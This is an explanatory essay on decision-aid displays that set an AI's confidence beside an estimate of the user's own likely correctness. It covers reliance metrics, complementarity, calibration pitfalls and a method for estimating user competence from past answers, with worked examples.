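# Showing users an estimate of their own likely correctness beside AI confidence

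## What the display shows and why anyone would want it

Some decision aids show users, for each case, how likely the AI is to be right and how likely the user is to be right without it. Suppose a user has to judge whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year, knowing only the stranger's age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The AI answers yes, and a gauge shows its confidence as 65%. A gauge beside it shows the user's estimated chance of being right as 74%. Above the gauges, the user reads that they are probably more likely than the AI to be right on this case. The user is then free to answer yes or no.

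The percentages are illustrative, but the task and layout come from *Who Should I Trust*, in which Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested a side-by-side display like this one in an income-prediction experiment.

The first gauge shows AI confidence, the probability the AI assigns to its answer being right in a given case. Many simple classifiers produce this number as a by-product. For large language models, researchers derive it from the probabilities of the words in the answer, or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. When a question has only two possible answers, AI confidence should not fall below 50%, because the other answer would then be more likely to be right.

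The second gauge shows a competence estimate, which is the system's estimate of the probability that the user would be right on this case without help. Ma and colleagues call it the human's "correctness likelihood". Their system computes it from how the user decided earlier cases, before the user answers the current one. The 74% is therefore the estimated chance that the user's own answer would be correct, whether yes or no.

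Neither figure is much use unless it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of a hundred answers the AI gives at 65% confidence, about 65 should be right. If only 50 are, the AI is overconfident at that level.

### Advice first or answer first

In what researchers call AI-assisted decision-making, the AI advises and a person decides. Institutions leave the decision to a person partly because the AI makes mistakes and partly for legal and ethical reasons, especially in fields such as medicine and criminal justice.

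Users can see the AI's advice at once, together with the case, or they can commit to a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used the second sequence for reading X-rays. Readers gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's diagnosis, its numerical confidence and a heatmap laid over the image. They then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on reliance. Users gave a first answer before seeing the advice in 20 of them and saw the advice at once in 4, so some papers used both sequences.

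Earlier research summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people who see the AI's advice before answering decide faster and feel more confident. People who answer first are less likely to follow bad advice, but experts who answer first also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

The order of presentation also limits what an experiment can measure. Switching means dropping one's first answer for the AI's after the two disagree, so it can be observed only if the user answers before seeing the advice. If the advice is there from the start, a user whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed the advice or reached the same answer independently. The 2023 side-by-side display showed the recommendation and both gauges at once, so that experiment could count agreement with the AI but not switching.

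### Counting reliance

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, write the two standard measures of bad reliance as fractions:

Over-reliance = wrong final answers on cases with wrong AI advice ÷ all cases with wrong AI advice

Under-reliance = wrong final answers on cases with right AI advice ÷ all cases with right AI advice

In an invented example, the AI and the unaided user each judge the same twenty yes-or-no cases, and each is right on fourteen, though not the same fourteen.

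| | User's first answer right | User's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 10 cases, all right at the end | 4 cases; the user switches on 2 and stays wrong on 2 |
| AI wrong | 4 cases; the user switches on 1 and ends wrong there | 2 cases, both wrong at the end |

The user ends up wrong on three of the six cases with wrong advice, so over-reliance is 50%. They also end up wrong on two of the fourteen cases with correct advice, so under-reliance is 14%. Weighting each rate by how often that kind of advice occurs gives a final error rate of 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.25. The weights matter when judging a display because the lower rate can produce more errors. If the AI is right on 90% of cases, under-reliance of 10% produces nine errors per hundred cases, while over-reliance of 80% produces eight.

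Eight of the twenty cases are complementary, meaning that either the person or the AI, but not both, would be right working alone. The user's choice between the two answers matters only in these cases. When a question has only two possible answers, every disagreement is a complementary case. A user who always chose the right source would score 18 out of 20, missing only the two cases that both would get wrong.

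The user in the example scores 15, or 75%, compared with 70% for either the person or the AI alone. This is called complementary performance, which means that the person and AI together are more accurate than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued for this standard because earlier studies had reported that explanations raised team accuracy in settings where the AI alone was more accurate than the team. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formally defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of an interaction, relative to a task and a dataset. A team meets this definition whether it beats its better member by one point or by twenty, so the size of the gain needs to be reported separately.

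Two studies measured how often people are right where current AI is wrong, and the reverse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three raters with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Always picking the right source would have given 78.0% accuracy, against the model's 65.3%. The possible gain is smaller when the gap in ability is wider. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a model about 19 points more accurate than its human raters, and found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Both studies left out tasks that were easy for the models. The share of items where only people are right must be lower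 on easier tasks, since people cannot correct more answers than the AI gets wrong.

Anyone comparing reliance figures across papers has to check the denominators. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. For the twenty cases above, this gives over-reliance of one in four and under-reliance of two in four, so the same user now looks too stubborn instead of too compliant. The formulas in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements and give one in eight and two in eight. Counting only disagreements usefully leaves out the two cases that the user would have missed anyway, which the report's first pair of fractions counts as over-reliance. But it requires the user's first answer, which a display that gives advice immediately does not collect.

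### What AI confidence leaves out

A user who disagrees with the AI needs to know whose answer is more likely to be right. AI confidence estimates only the AI's chance of being right, so the user also needs an estimate of their own. But designers have used AI confidence alone to influence how much users rely on the AI, either by displaying it or by setting a threshold, often around 70%, below which the interface encourages users to doubt the AI's answer.

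Ma and colleagues objected in 2023 that such a threshold can steer users toward the less reliable source. If the AI's confidence is 60% and the user has a 52% chance of being right, encouraging doubt favors the user's weaker judgment. If the figures are 85% for the AI and 93% for the user, encouraging trust favors the AI's weaker judgment. The system should encourage trust or doubt based on which figure is higher, which requires an estimate of the user's likely correctness.

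Without an estimate of their own likely correctness, users rely on self-confidence, the probability of being right that they report or feel. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict from short summaries of company earnings calls whether a share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI prediction with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80%, chosen at random. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its prediction in 23% of cases if their self-confidence was above the median and in 42% if it was below. The AI's stated accuracy made less difference. They switched in 36% of disagreements when it was 80% and in 27% when it was 51%.

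Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, saw the same tendency among 27 people solving visual puzzles. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. That analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. Neither experiment manipulated self-confidence, so something else, such as the difficulty of the case, could partly explain the link.

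Self-confidence is a sensible guide for people who feel surest where they are most often right, but it often tracks accuracy poorly. Overconfident users dismiss good advice, which adds to under-reliance, and underconfident users accept bad advice, which adds to over-reliance. Showing AI confidence might make matters worse. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's self-confidence drifts toward the confidence the AI displays, which would alter their calibration if their accuracy stayed the same.

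The competence estimate is meant to replace this unreliable feeling. It should do so only if it tracks the user's accuracy better than their self-confidence does, which has to be tested and may vary by task and person. The estimate draws on a record of the user's past decisions, which their vanity doesn't distort. But the user may know things about the case that aren't in the system's data. For example, someone who used to do the stranger's job has a good idea of what it pays, and an estimate built from five attributes and a few earlier answers will miss that.

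### Per-case estimates, overall scores and reported confidence

A simpler display would show users how often they are right overall. This score is easier to compute and explain, but it is the same for every case. For example, a user might be right on 90% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half, while the AI is right on 70% of each. Both would score 70% overall, which gives no reason to prefer either. Accurate per-case estimates would favour the user on the first half and the AI on the second, and a user who followed them would be right 80% of the time.

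An overall score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for this purpose. A gauge that shows 70% on every case is perfectly calibrated if the user is right on 70% of them, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate the cases the user will get right from those the user will get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point about the AI. It argues that overall accuracy leaves users uninformed about individual predictions, and that confidence scores help only to the extent that they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the only score puzzle solvers saw for the AI was an overall one of about 76%. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, still far below that score.

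*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied how an illusion of competence interferes with appropriate reliance on AI, and used a tutorial to correct people's assessment of their overall ability at the task. Ma and colleagues replied in 2024 that reliance requires a judgment on each case. People with a realistic view of their average accuracy can still trust themselves on the wrong cases.

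Reported confidence comes from the user and often isn't a probability, but it is easy to mistake for a competence estimate because it also varies from case to case. The 2024 study by Ma and colleagues used a slider from 50% to 100%, so a user's answer can be shown directly beside an AI's 65%. The X-ray readers used a seven-point scale, and a five on that scale can't be converted to a percentage until someone has checked how often people who report a five are right.

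A system can also predict how confident a user will feel. Takayanagi and colleagues used traits of the person and features of the case to train models that could tell high from low self-confidence with about 67% accuracy. If a display presented this predicted feeling as the user's chance of being right, it would repeat any overconfidence back to them. Even a label can confuse the two. Under the heading "your confidence", the 74% on the income screen would look like something the user had reported. Ma and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by calling the figure the "probability of making a correct decision" and saying that the system had estimated it.

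## When comparing the two probabilities can improve decisions

If both figures on a side-by-side display are accurate, the user does best by following whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. This choice depends only on which figure is higher.

Earlier guidance used only the AI's confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reasoned that people should in theory rely on the AI when its confidence is high and on their own judgment when it is low. For 100 invented cases of three kinds, the table shows the expected number of right answers under this rule, with the usual threshold of 0.7, and under a policy of comparing the AI's confidence with the user's estimated chance of being correct.

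| Cases | AI's chance of being right | Person's chance | Always the AI | Always the person | 0.7 threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 36 | 28 | 36 (AI) | 36 (AI) |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 18 | 15 | 15 (person) | 18 (AI) |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 22.5 (AI) | 25.5 (person) |
| 100 | | | 76.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 |

The threshold does worse than always following the AI because it leaves the 30 hardest cases to a person who is guessing. It also keeps the AI's answer on the 30 cases where the person is better. Comparing the two probabilities gives three more right answers than always following the AI, all from those last 30 cases (30 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 3). More generally, the gain over always following the AI is the person's probability of being right minus the AI's, summed over the cases where the person's is higher.

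These totals assume that the user always follows the comparison. A user who follows it in a random half of cases and otherwise keeps their own answer scores 74, the average of 79.5 and 68.5. That is better than working alone but worse than always accepting the AI's answer, which scores 76.5. To match the AI, this user would have to follow the comparison in about 73% of cases. A user who follows it half the time and otherwise accepts the AI's answer scores 78.

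A fixed threshold on AI confidence is the right rule only for someone whose accuracy is the same on every case. *Beyond Accuracy* derives a "switch-point" for such a person, the level of AI confidence at which the AI becomes as likely to be right as they are. Below it they should trust themselves, and above it the AI. Someone who performs at chance should always defer. A threshold of 0.7 fails for the person in the table, even though it is close to their overall accuracy of 68.5%, because their accuracy ranges from 50% to 85%. When Ma and colleagues tried both rules on 30 people's unaided answers, comparing the two probabilities picked the right source on 76.4% of complementary cases, and a 0.7 threshold did so on 66.7%.

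### What a disagreement reveals

When the two answers differ, the disagreement is itself evidence about who is right. Write *h* for the person's chance of being right on a case and *a* for the AI's. Suppose the question has two possible answers and that the two make their errors independently. They can then disagree in two ways. The person is right and the AI wrong with probability h(1 − a), and the AI is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − h). So:

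P(person right | they disagree) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

With h = 0.6 and a = 0.8, the two terms are 0.12 and 0.32. The user and the AI disagree on 44% of such cases, and the user is right in about 27% of those disagreements. A gauge showing 60% could easily mislead users into thinking their answer is still more likely right than wrong after the AI has disagreed.

With h = 0.65 and a = 0.70, h(1 − a) is 0.195 and a(1 − h) is 0.245. The person and the AI again disagree on 44% of cases, but the person is now right in about 0.44 of those disagreements, so picking the wrong source makes little difference. Always picking the weaker source instead of the stronger one lowers accuracy by a(1 − h) − h(1 − a), which simplifies to a − h. This is five fewer right answers per hundred cases in this example, compared with twenty in the previous one.

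The rule is fairly tolerant of small errors in the competence estimate. If the estimate is three points off, it can reverse which probability is higher only when the true gap is under three points, and the reversal then loses fewer than three right answers per hundred cases. Larger errors can reverse wider gaps and lose more right answers.

### Shared errors

People and AI often fail on the same cases. Shi and colleagues correct for this with C, the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. They subtract C from both terms, so the probability that only the person is right becomes h(1 − a) − C, and the probability that only the AI is right becomes a(1 − h) − C. With h = 0.6, a = 0.8 and C = 0.05, these are 0.07 and 0.27. The correction lowers the share of cases where the two disagree from 44% to 34%, and the person's chance of being right in those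 cases from 27% to 21%.

The difference between the terms is still a − h, so shared errors don't change which source to prefer. They make disagreements rarer and increase the share in which the better source is right.

The table shows how large the correction can be in real data. It includes two of the seven clinical studies collected in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. It also includes the safety-related items from Shi and colleagues, where the "person" is a committee of three. The expected figures come from applying the independence formula to each pair's overall accuracy.

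| | Person / AI accuracy | Exactly one right: expected | Exactly one right: observed | Person's share of these: expected | Person's share: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans, simulated AI | 76% / 80% | 34% | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| Colorectal endoscopy videos, real AI | 77% / 73% | 38% | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| AI safety items, Sonnet | 63% / 65% | 46% | 28% | 47% | 45% |

The MRI results fit the independence formula almost perfectly, but that AI was simulated, and its errors may not resemble a real model's. In the other two rows, there are over a third fewer complementary cases than the formula predicts, but the person's share of them differs from the prediction by only two or three percentage points.

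Part of the overlap between the user's errors and the AI's comes from mixing easy and hard cases. Even if their errors are independent among cases of equal difficulty, they look correlated when all cases are combined, because both the user and the AI fail more often on the hard ones. A per-case estimate that captures difficulty removes this part of the overlap, but not the part that arises when the same detail misleads both.

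The interface can increase the overlap between users' errors and the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while committees whose members chose their answers after seeing three candidate answers from the model were right on only 20.6%. The researchers can't confirm that they assigned raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Still, the result suggests a problem with showing the AI's answer and both probabilities at once. The competence estimate describes an unaided person, and a user who has already read the AI's answer may no longer have an independent one to use instead.

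Overlap is a bigger problem for users who doubt the AI's confidence figure. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a forecaster who knows only that the AI's numerical forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the forecaster's, a cautious adjustment toward the AI is guaranteed to help on average. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or the forecaster poor enough, to offset the correlation. On forecasting and social science benchmarks, human and language-model errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to consider factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably eliminate it.

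### Why calibrating each figure separately isn't enough

The worked example depends on the person actually being right 85% of the time on cases where the AI's confidence is 75%. Calibrating the two estimates separately doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose the AI shows 90% confidence on 50 cases and 60% on another 50, and is right on 45 of the first group and 30 of the second. The person's estimated chance of being correct is 75% on every case, and they are right on 75 of the 100. Both figures are therefore calibrated. But the person is right on all 50 cases in the first group and only 25 in the second. Following whichever has the higher probability means using the AI's answers for the first group and the person's for the second, which gives 45 + 25 = 70 correct answers. Either of them alone would have given 75.

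Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this danger is general. Any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same party. The only safe exception is to defer to a party who is certain, because a calibrated 100% prediction is right whatever the other party thinks, which is not guaranteed at 95%.

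The comparison may still work in a particular workplace, but the theorem implies that someone has to check, using cases that both the person and the AI have answered. According to Peng and colleagues, predictions can be combined successfully if they are independent or if there is data on how the parties perform jointly. For a side-by-side display, the check should test whether the competence estimate is accurate at each level of AI confidence. In the example above, it would have shown that the person is right 100% of the time at one level and 50% at the other.

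An experiment with 703 participants suggests that how well the AI's confidence lines up with the user's own affects real decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had people guess the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. Participants stated their confidence, saw the AI's and could then revise their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups. The researchers changed how well the two confidence levels lined up by varying which cards people saw. In a well-aligned group, the outcome was rarely less likely when both the participant and the AI were more confident in it.

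When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by an estimated 15 points or more. Recalibrating the AI's confidence separately for different levels of participants' confidence improved performance in the worst-aligned group by only about 2 points. The study used participants' confidence in themselves, while a side-by-side display uses an estimate of their competence, but the same statistical problem affects both.

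### What limits the gain

Even accurate estimates capture only part of the improvement that is theoretically possible. In the 100-case example, if errors are independent within each kind of case, the person is right and the AI wrong on about 15 cases. Someone who could spot all of them would score almost 92. Comparing the probabilities scores 79.5 because it selects one source for each kind of case, without identifying which of the 30 cases at 0.75 and 0.85 the person will miss. Finer estimates would bring the score closer to 92.

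As AI improves, there is less room to improve on its decisions. Shi and colleagues rejected one test, on detecting hidden backdoors in code, because a model was already right 95.8% of the time. No person, display or rule could raise that accuracy by more than 4.2 percentage points.

A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still improve a joint decision. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked neuroscientists and Llama 2 language models to tell real study abstracts from altered ones. The models were more accurate, but adding a human judgment improved every team of models when a statistical formula weighted each answer by its confidence. Without the confidence weights, the benefit was no longer reliable. The researchers avoided the strongest models available, reasoning that people could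 have nothing to add to a much more accurate model.

Comparing the two probabilities can improve on a fixed policy only if the AI is more likely to be correct in some cases and the person in others. If the person in the worked example were right on 70% of the last 30 cases instead of 85%, the AI would have the higher probability in every group, and the display would always favor following the AI. That could still help users who would otherwise trust themselves too much, but telling them once before they started would give them the same information. Xu and colleagues tested automatic selection rules on a task like this, where the AI was about 19 points ahead of the human raters, and the rules kept the AI's answer on roughly 93–99% of items.

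In the clinical studies, people settled disagreements with the AI unaided. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if nobody abandons an answer both parties share, a team is more accurate than both its members only if two conditions hold. The person must be right in more than half of the disagreements settled in the person's favor, and the AI must be right in more than half of those settled in its favor. Choosing the answer more likely to be correct meets both conditions on average, provided the comparison is accurate and each party has the higher probability in some cases.

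In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their counts suggest that clinicians corrected the AI often enough and too often overruled it when it was right. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they kept their first answer 74% of the time. They kept 86% of their right answers, but also 66% of their wrong ones. An accurate comparison of the two probabilities would have given them reason to defer to the AI more often.

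### Adding the user's own evidence

The comparison is based on the information available to the system, but the user may know more about the case. Psychologists call an extreme case of this a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been.

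Most private knowledge is less decisive, so the user has to weigh it against the two figures, which is easier with odds. At h = 0.6 and a = 0.8, with independent errors, the odds that the user is right in a disagreement are 0.12 to 0.32, or 3 to 8. Suppose the user once did the stranger's job and remembers what it paid. If such a memory is five times as likely when the user's answer is right as when the AI's is, the odds become 15 to 8, a 65% chance, and the user should overrule the AI. If it is only twice as likely, the odds are 6 to 8 and the AI is still more likely to be right. In the near-tie at 0.65 and 0.70, evidence only about 1.3 times as likely is enough to favor the user's answer, so the user's own knowledge should count most in close calls.

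The user's evidence has to be new to the AI, though. A user who overrules the AI because the stranger works 60 hours a week is counting a fact the AI has already considered. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake by treating the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. When the person and the AI share little information, advice helps even these users. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. The paper derives these results from a mathematical model and does not test them on people.

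A competence estimate based on a user's track record already includes the average benefit of what the user tends to know. The user should therefore adjust the estimate only when they know much more or much less than usual about the case.

People may also find it hard to judge how much an extra fact improves their own predictions. In their income-prediction experiment, Zhang and colleagues told some participants that the AI had not seen the marital status of the person whose income they were predicting, and labeled it on screen as extra information for them. Marital status was the most important single attribute in the data, yet removing it lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other attributes carried much of the same information. Showing AI confidence helped participants judge when to trust the AI, but that was not enough to make their decisions more accurate.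 The researchers suggested that people may also need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the AI's errors.

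## Estimating a person's chance of being right, and checking the estimate

In a small pilot for their 2023 income-prediction study, Ma and colleagues tried the easiest way to estimate users' competence, which is to ask them how likely they are to be right. They found no statistical relationship between people's stated confidence and their accuracy.

A small pilot can miss a weak relationship between confidence and correctness, but a larger study of experts also found almost none. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals. The editors read short descriptions of published research ideas, sorted them into four quality tiers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A tier choice was correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the work.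 Over 384 ratings, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Average confidence was 3.58 when the editors were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. Among 174 junior researchers, the correlation was 0.095, which was statistically significant but too small to be of much use. Career stage and familiarity with the topic didn't predict the editors' accuracy either, so a job title can't be used in place of a competence estimate.

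It was hard for the editors to know their own accuracy on this task. They were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they barely agreed with one another about the tiers. A journal's standing is also only a rough proxy for the quality of an idea. If the "right answer" is noisy, even people with good insight into their own judgment will show a weak correlation.

On other tasks, self-confidence does help predict whether a person is right. The neuroscientists in Yáñez and colleagues' study were more often right when they were more confident, which is why weighting answers by confidence helped there. The same researchers also analysed more than 7,000 answers from people sorting heavily distorted photographs into 16 categories, and there the weighting made no difference to teams of people and machines. A designer therefore has to test self-confidence on the task at hand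 before using or dismissing it.

When users rate their confidence also matters, because a rating given after the AI's advice can't stand in for their chance of being right without it. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, puzzle solvers grew more confident after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation, but the explanation didn't improve their accuracy, which was 49.8% before it and 48.8% after. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where AI help improved people's performance but widened the gap between their performance and their own assessment of it.

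### From twenty answers to a percentage

Ma and colleagues assumed that people tend to handle similar problems in similar ways, so a person's accuracy on similar cases should predict their accuracy on the current one. But a new user hasn't answered many similar cases, so the researchers built a model of how the user decides and ran it on cases the user had never seen.

1. The user judges 20 strangers' incomes without AI help and without learning which answers were right.
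2. The system fits a decision tree to those answers. A decision tree is a series of questions about the stranger's attributes that ends in a prediction, and here it predicts what the user would say, not what the stranger earns. Ma and colleagues used the software's default settings, under which a tree normally keeps adding questions until it reproduces every answer it was given, slips included.
3. The system turns the tree into if-then rules, such as "if married and over 13 years of education, then above $50,000". Users look back over their 20 answers and add, delete or change rules. A button shows how many of their past answers conflict with a rule. The original tree still decides any case that the edited rules don't cover.
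4. For each new case, the system finds the 10 most similar people in the AI's training data, which holds about 34,000 people with known incomes. It applies the user's rules to those 10, compares the results with the true incomes and computes a score.

The score, CL (short for correctness likelihood), is:

CL = (1/N) × Σ [w × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 / (2 + d)

N is the number of similar cases, here 10, and d is the distance between a similar case and the current one, calculated from their attributes. At distance zero, w is 1, so a right answer adds a full point and a wrong one adds nothing. As the distance grows, w falls toward zero and the case counts as half a point whether the answer was right or wrong. Ma and colleagues based the constant 2 on the median distance between any two cases in the training data. They picked 10 neighbors because fewer would make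 the score unstable and more would bring in cases that aren't very similar.

If the user's rules get 8 of the 10 right and all 10 are at distance 1, then w is 2/3 and the score is (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.70. At distance 2, w is 1/2 and the score is 0.65.

| Rules right on | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
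| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The user has not judged any of these 10 people. The gauge shows a simulated user's discounted accuracy on neighboring cases, so the percentage depends on how well 20 answers and some edited rules reproduce the real user's judgments.

### How well the method did in tests

Ma and colleagues first tested the editing screen on 20 people. Ten edited the decision tree itself, and the other 10 edited the if-then rules. Seven of those who edited the tree said it couldn't represent how they had made their decisions. One said he sometimes looked at age first and sometimes at education. Three found the tree hard to read. The researchers chose the rules because of these interviews, which covered people's impressions but not the accuracy of the resulting models.

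Ma and colleagues then tested the whole method on 30 people recruited online, who judged 20 cases, edited their rules and judged 20 more, all without AI help. The unedited trees correctly predicted 77.5% of the later answers and the edited rules 80.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the trees were already close to people's reasoning, so there was little to correct. A designer could reasonably skip the editing if users have little time.

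The 80.7% should also be compared with a baseline. People in an earlier pilot got about 70% of such cases right, so predicting the correct answer every time would match about 70% of their answers without using any information about them. A stricter baseline would predict the most common answer among other people. Unless the rules do better than that, they may only capture how people in general judge incomes, rather than how this user does.

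Ma and colleagues next compared each person's average score with their actual accuracy on the last 20 cases and found a correlation of 0.482. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.72. The noise in measuring accuracy over 20 cases would lower the correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger.

The bigger problem is that this correlation compares people, so it doesn't show whether the gauge can distinguish the cases a user gets right from the ones they get wrong. A gauge that showed each user their true average accuracy on every case would produce an excellent correlation but could not make that distinction.

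The earlier result for complementary cases is more relevant to the display. Comparing AI confidence with the person's estimated chance of being right picked the right source in 76.4% of these cases, while the 0.7 threshold did so in 66.7%. The threshold is a fair baseline because people were right about 70% of the time, so using it amounts to comparing AI confidence with a fixed estimate of 70%. The gap of about 10 points therefore measures the benefit of letting the estimate vary.

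If people's errors are independent of the AI's, each person has about eight complementary cases in 20, so the gain is less than one case per person. Ma and colleagues call the improvement "not very large". All 30 people judged the same 20 test cases. The significance test accounts for differences between people but not between sets of cases, so a different 20 cases could have produced a larger or smaller gap. The result also doesn't show that the estimate has to be personal, because an average of other people's answers would also vary from case to case and might have done as well.

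### The pull toward 50%

The formula discounts the user's record when similar cases are far away, but it doesn't change the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI is 70% confident and the user's rules are right on 8 of the 10 neighbors. At distance 1 the display shows a tie, and at distance 2 it shows 65% for the user, which puts the AI ahead. When all 10 neighbors are equally far away, the discount can turn a lead for the user into a lead for the AI but can't do the reverse, because AI confidence on a yes-or-no question never falls below 50%.

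The discount should be small for ordinary cases. The 10 nearest of 34,000 people will usually be much closer to the case than two randomly chosen people are to each other, so w will be near 1. The discount is largest for unusual cases, such as a 70-year-old who works 80 hours a week. The AI's training data also contains few similar people, but the formula doesn't account for that.

Some discount is justified because the user doesn't always follow the rules. The edited rules mispredicted 19.3% of answers. If those misses fall at random, a user whose rules are right on 80% of cases will be right on about 68% (0.8 × 0.807 + 0.2 × 0.193). The formula applies this discount at a distance of about 1.3, so it would overestimate the user's accuracy when neighbors are closer than that and underestimate it when they are farther away.

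The misses may not be random, though. People might depart from their rules because they have noticed something the rules leave out, which would make them more accurate than their rules. Comparing scores with actual accuracy at each level would show which effect is stronger. The correlation and the result for complementary cases don't test this.

The user's overall accuracy, or that of a typical user, would be a better fallback than 50%. With a fallback of 70%, the estimate for a user whose rules get 8 of 10 right at distance 2 would be 0.75 instead of 0.65. Estimates for unfamiliar cases would then be close to the usual accuracy rather than to chance.

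### How many answers an estimate needs

Twenty answers are too few to estimate a person's accuracy precisely. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of answers. For someone who is right 70% of the time, 20 answers give a standard error of about 10 points, so the observed score will usually fall between 50% and 90%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 0.21 / 0.02², or 525 answers.

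Simulating the user doesn't solve this problem, because however many simulated answers the rules produce, they are based only on 20 real ones and the user's own edits. Dividing the record into kinds of cases makes the problem worse. If the 20 answers are split evenly among four kinds, each kind has only five answers, and the estimate of the user's accuracy on it has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

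A 10-point error in the estimate does less harm when a system uses the estimate to choose between the user's answer and the AI's than when it shows the user the number. If the true accuracy of the user and the AI differs by 5 points, an estimate this noisy will rank the less accurate one higher about 31% of the time. That falls to about 16% at a gap of 10 points and about 2% at 20. A wrong choice lowers accuracy only by the size of the gap, so the expected loss is about 1.5 right answers per hundred at a gap of 5 or 10 points and under 0.5 at 20. But a user whose true figure is 70% could easily be shown 58% or 82%, and a later section covers the harm that can do.

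Noisy personal scores should also be adjusted toward the group's average. In the main experiment, 59 people worked without AI help and scored 72.1% on average over 20 cases, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points. With 20 cases, luck alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 10 points, so people's true abilities may differ much less than their scores.

Suppose users' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The group average should then get about as much weight as 40 of a user's own answers. For a user who got 17 of 20 right (85%), the best estimate of true accuracy is (17 + 0.7 × 40) / (20 + 40) = 75%.

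### Other ways to make the estimate

**Past accuracy on similar cases.** A system with a long record of a user's decisions can count how often the user was right on similar cases. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) applies this method to groups of experts who classify images. Its system uses conformal prediction, which makes a model return a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it sends the image to the expert who has been best at telling those particular answers apart in the past. An expert who confuses two harmless kinds of skin lesion could still be the best person to tell a mole from a melanoma.

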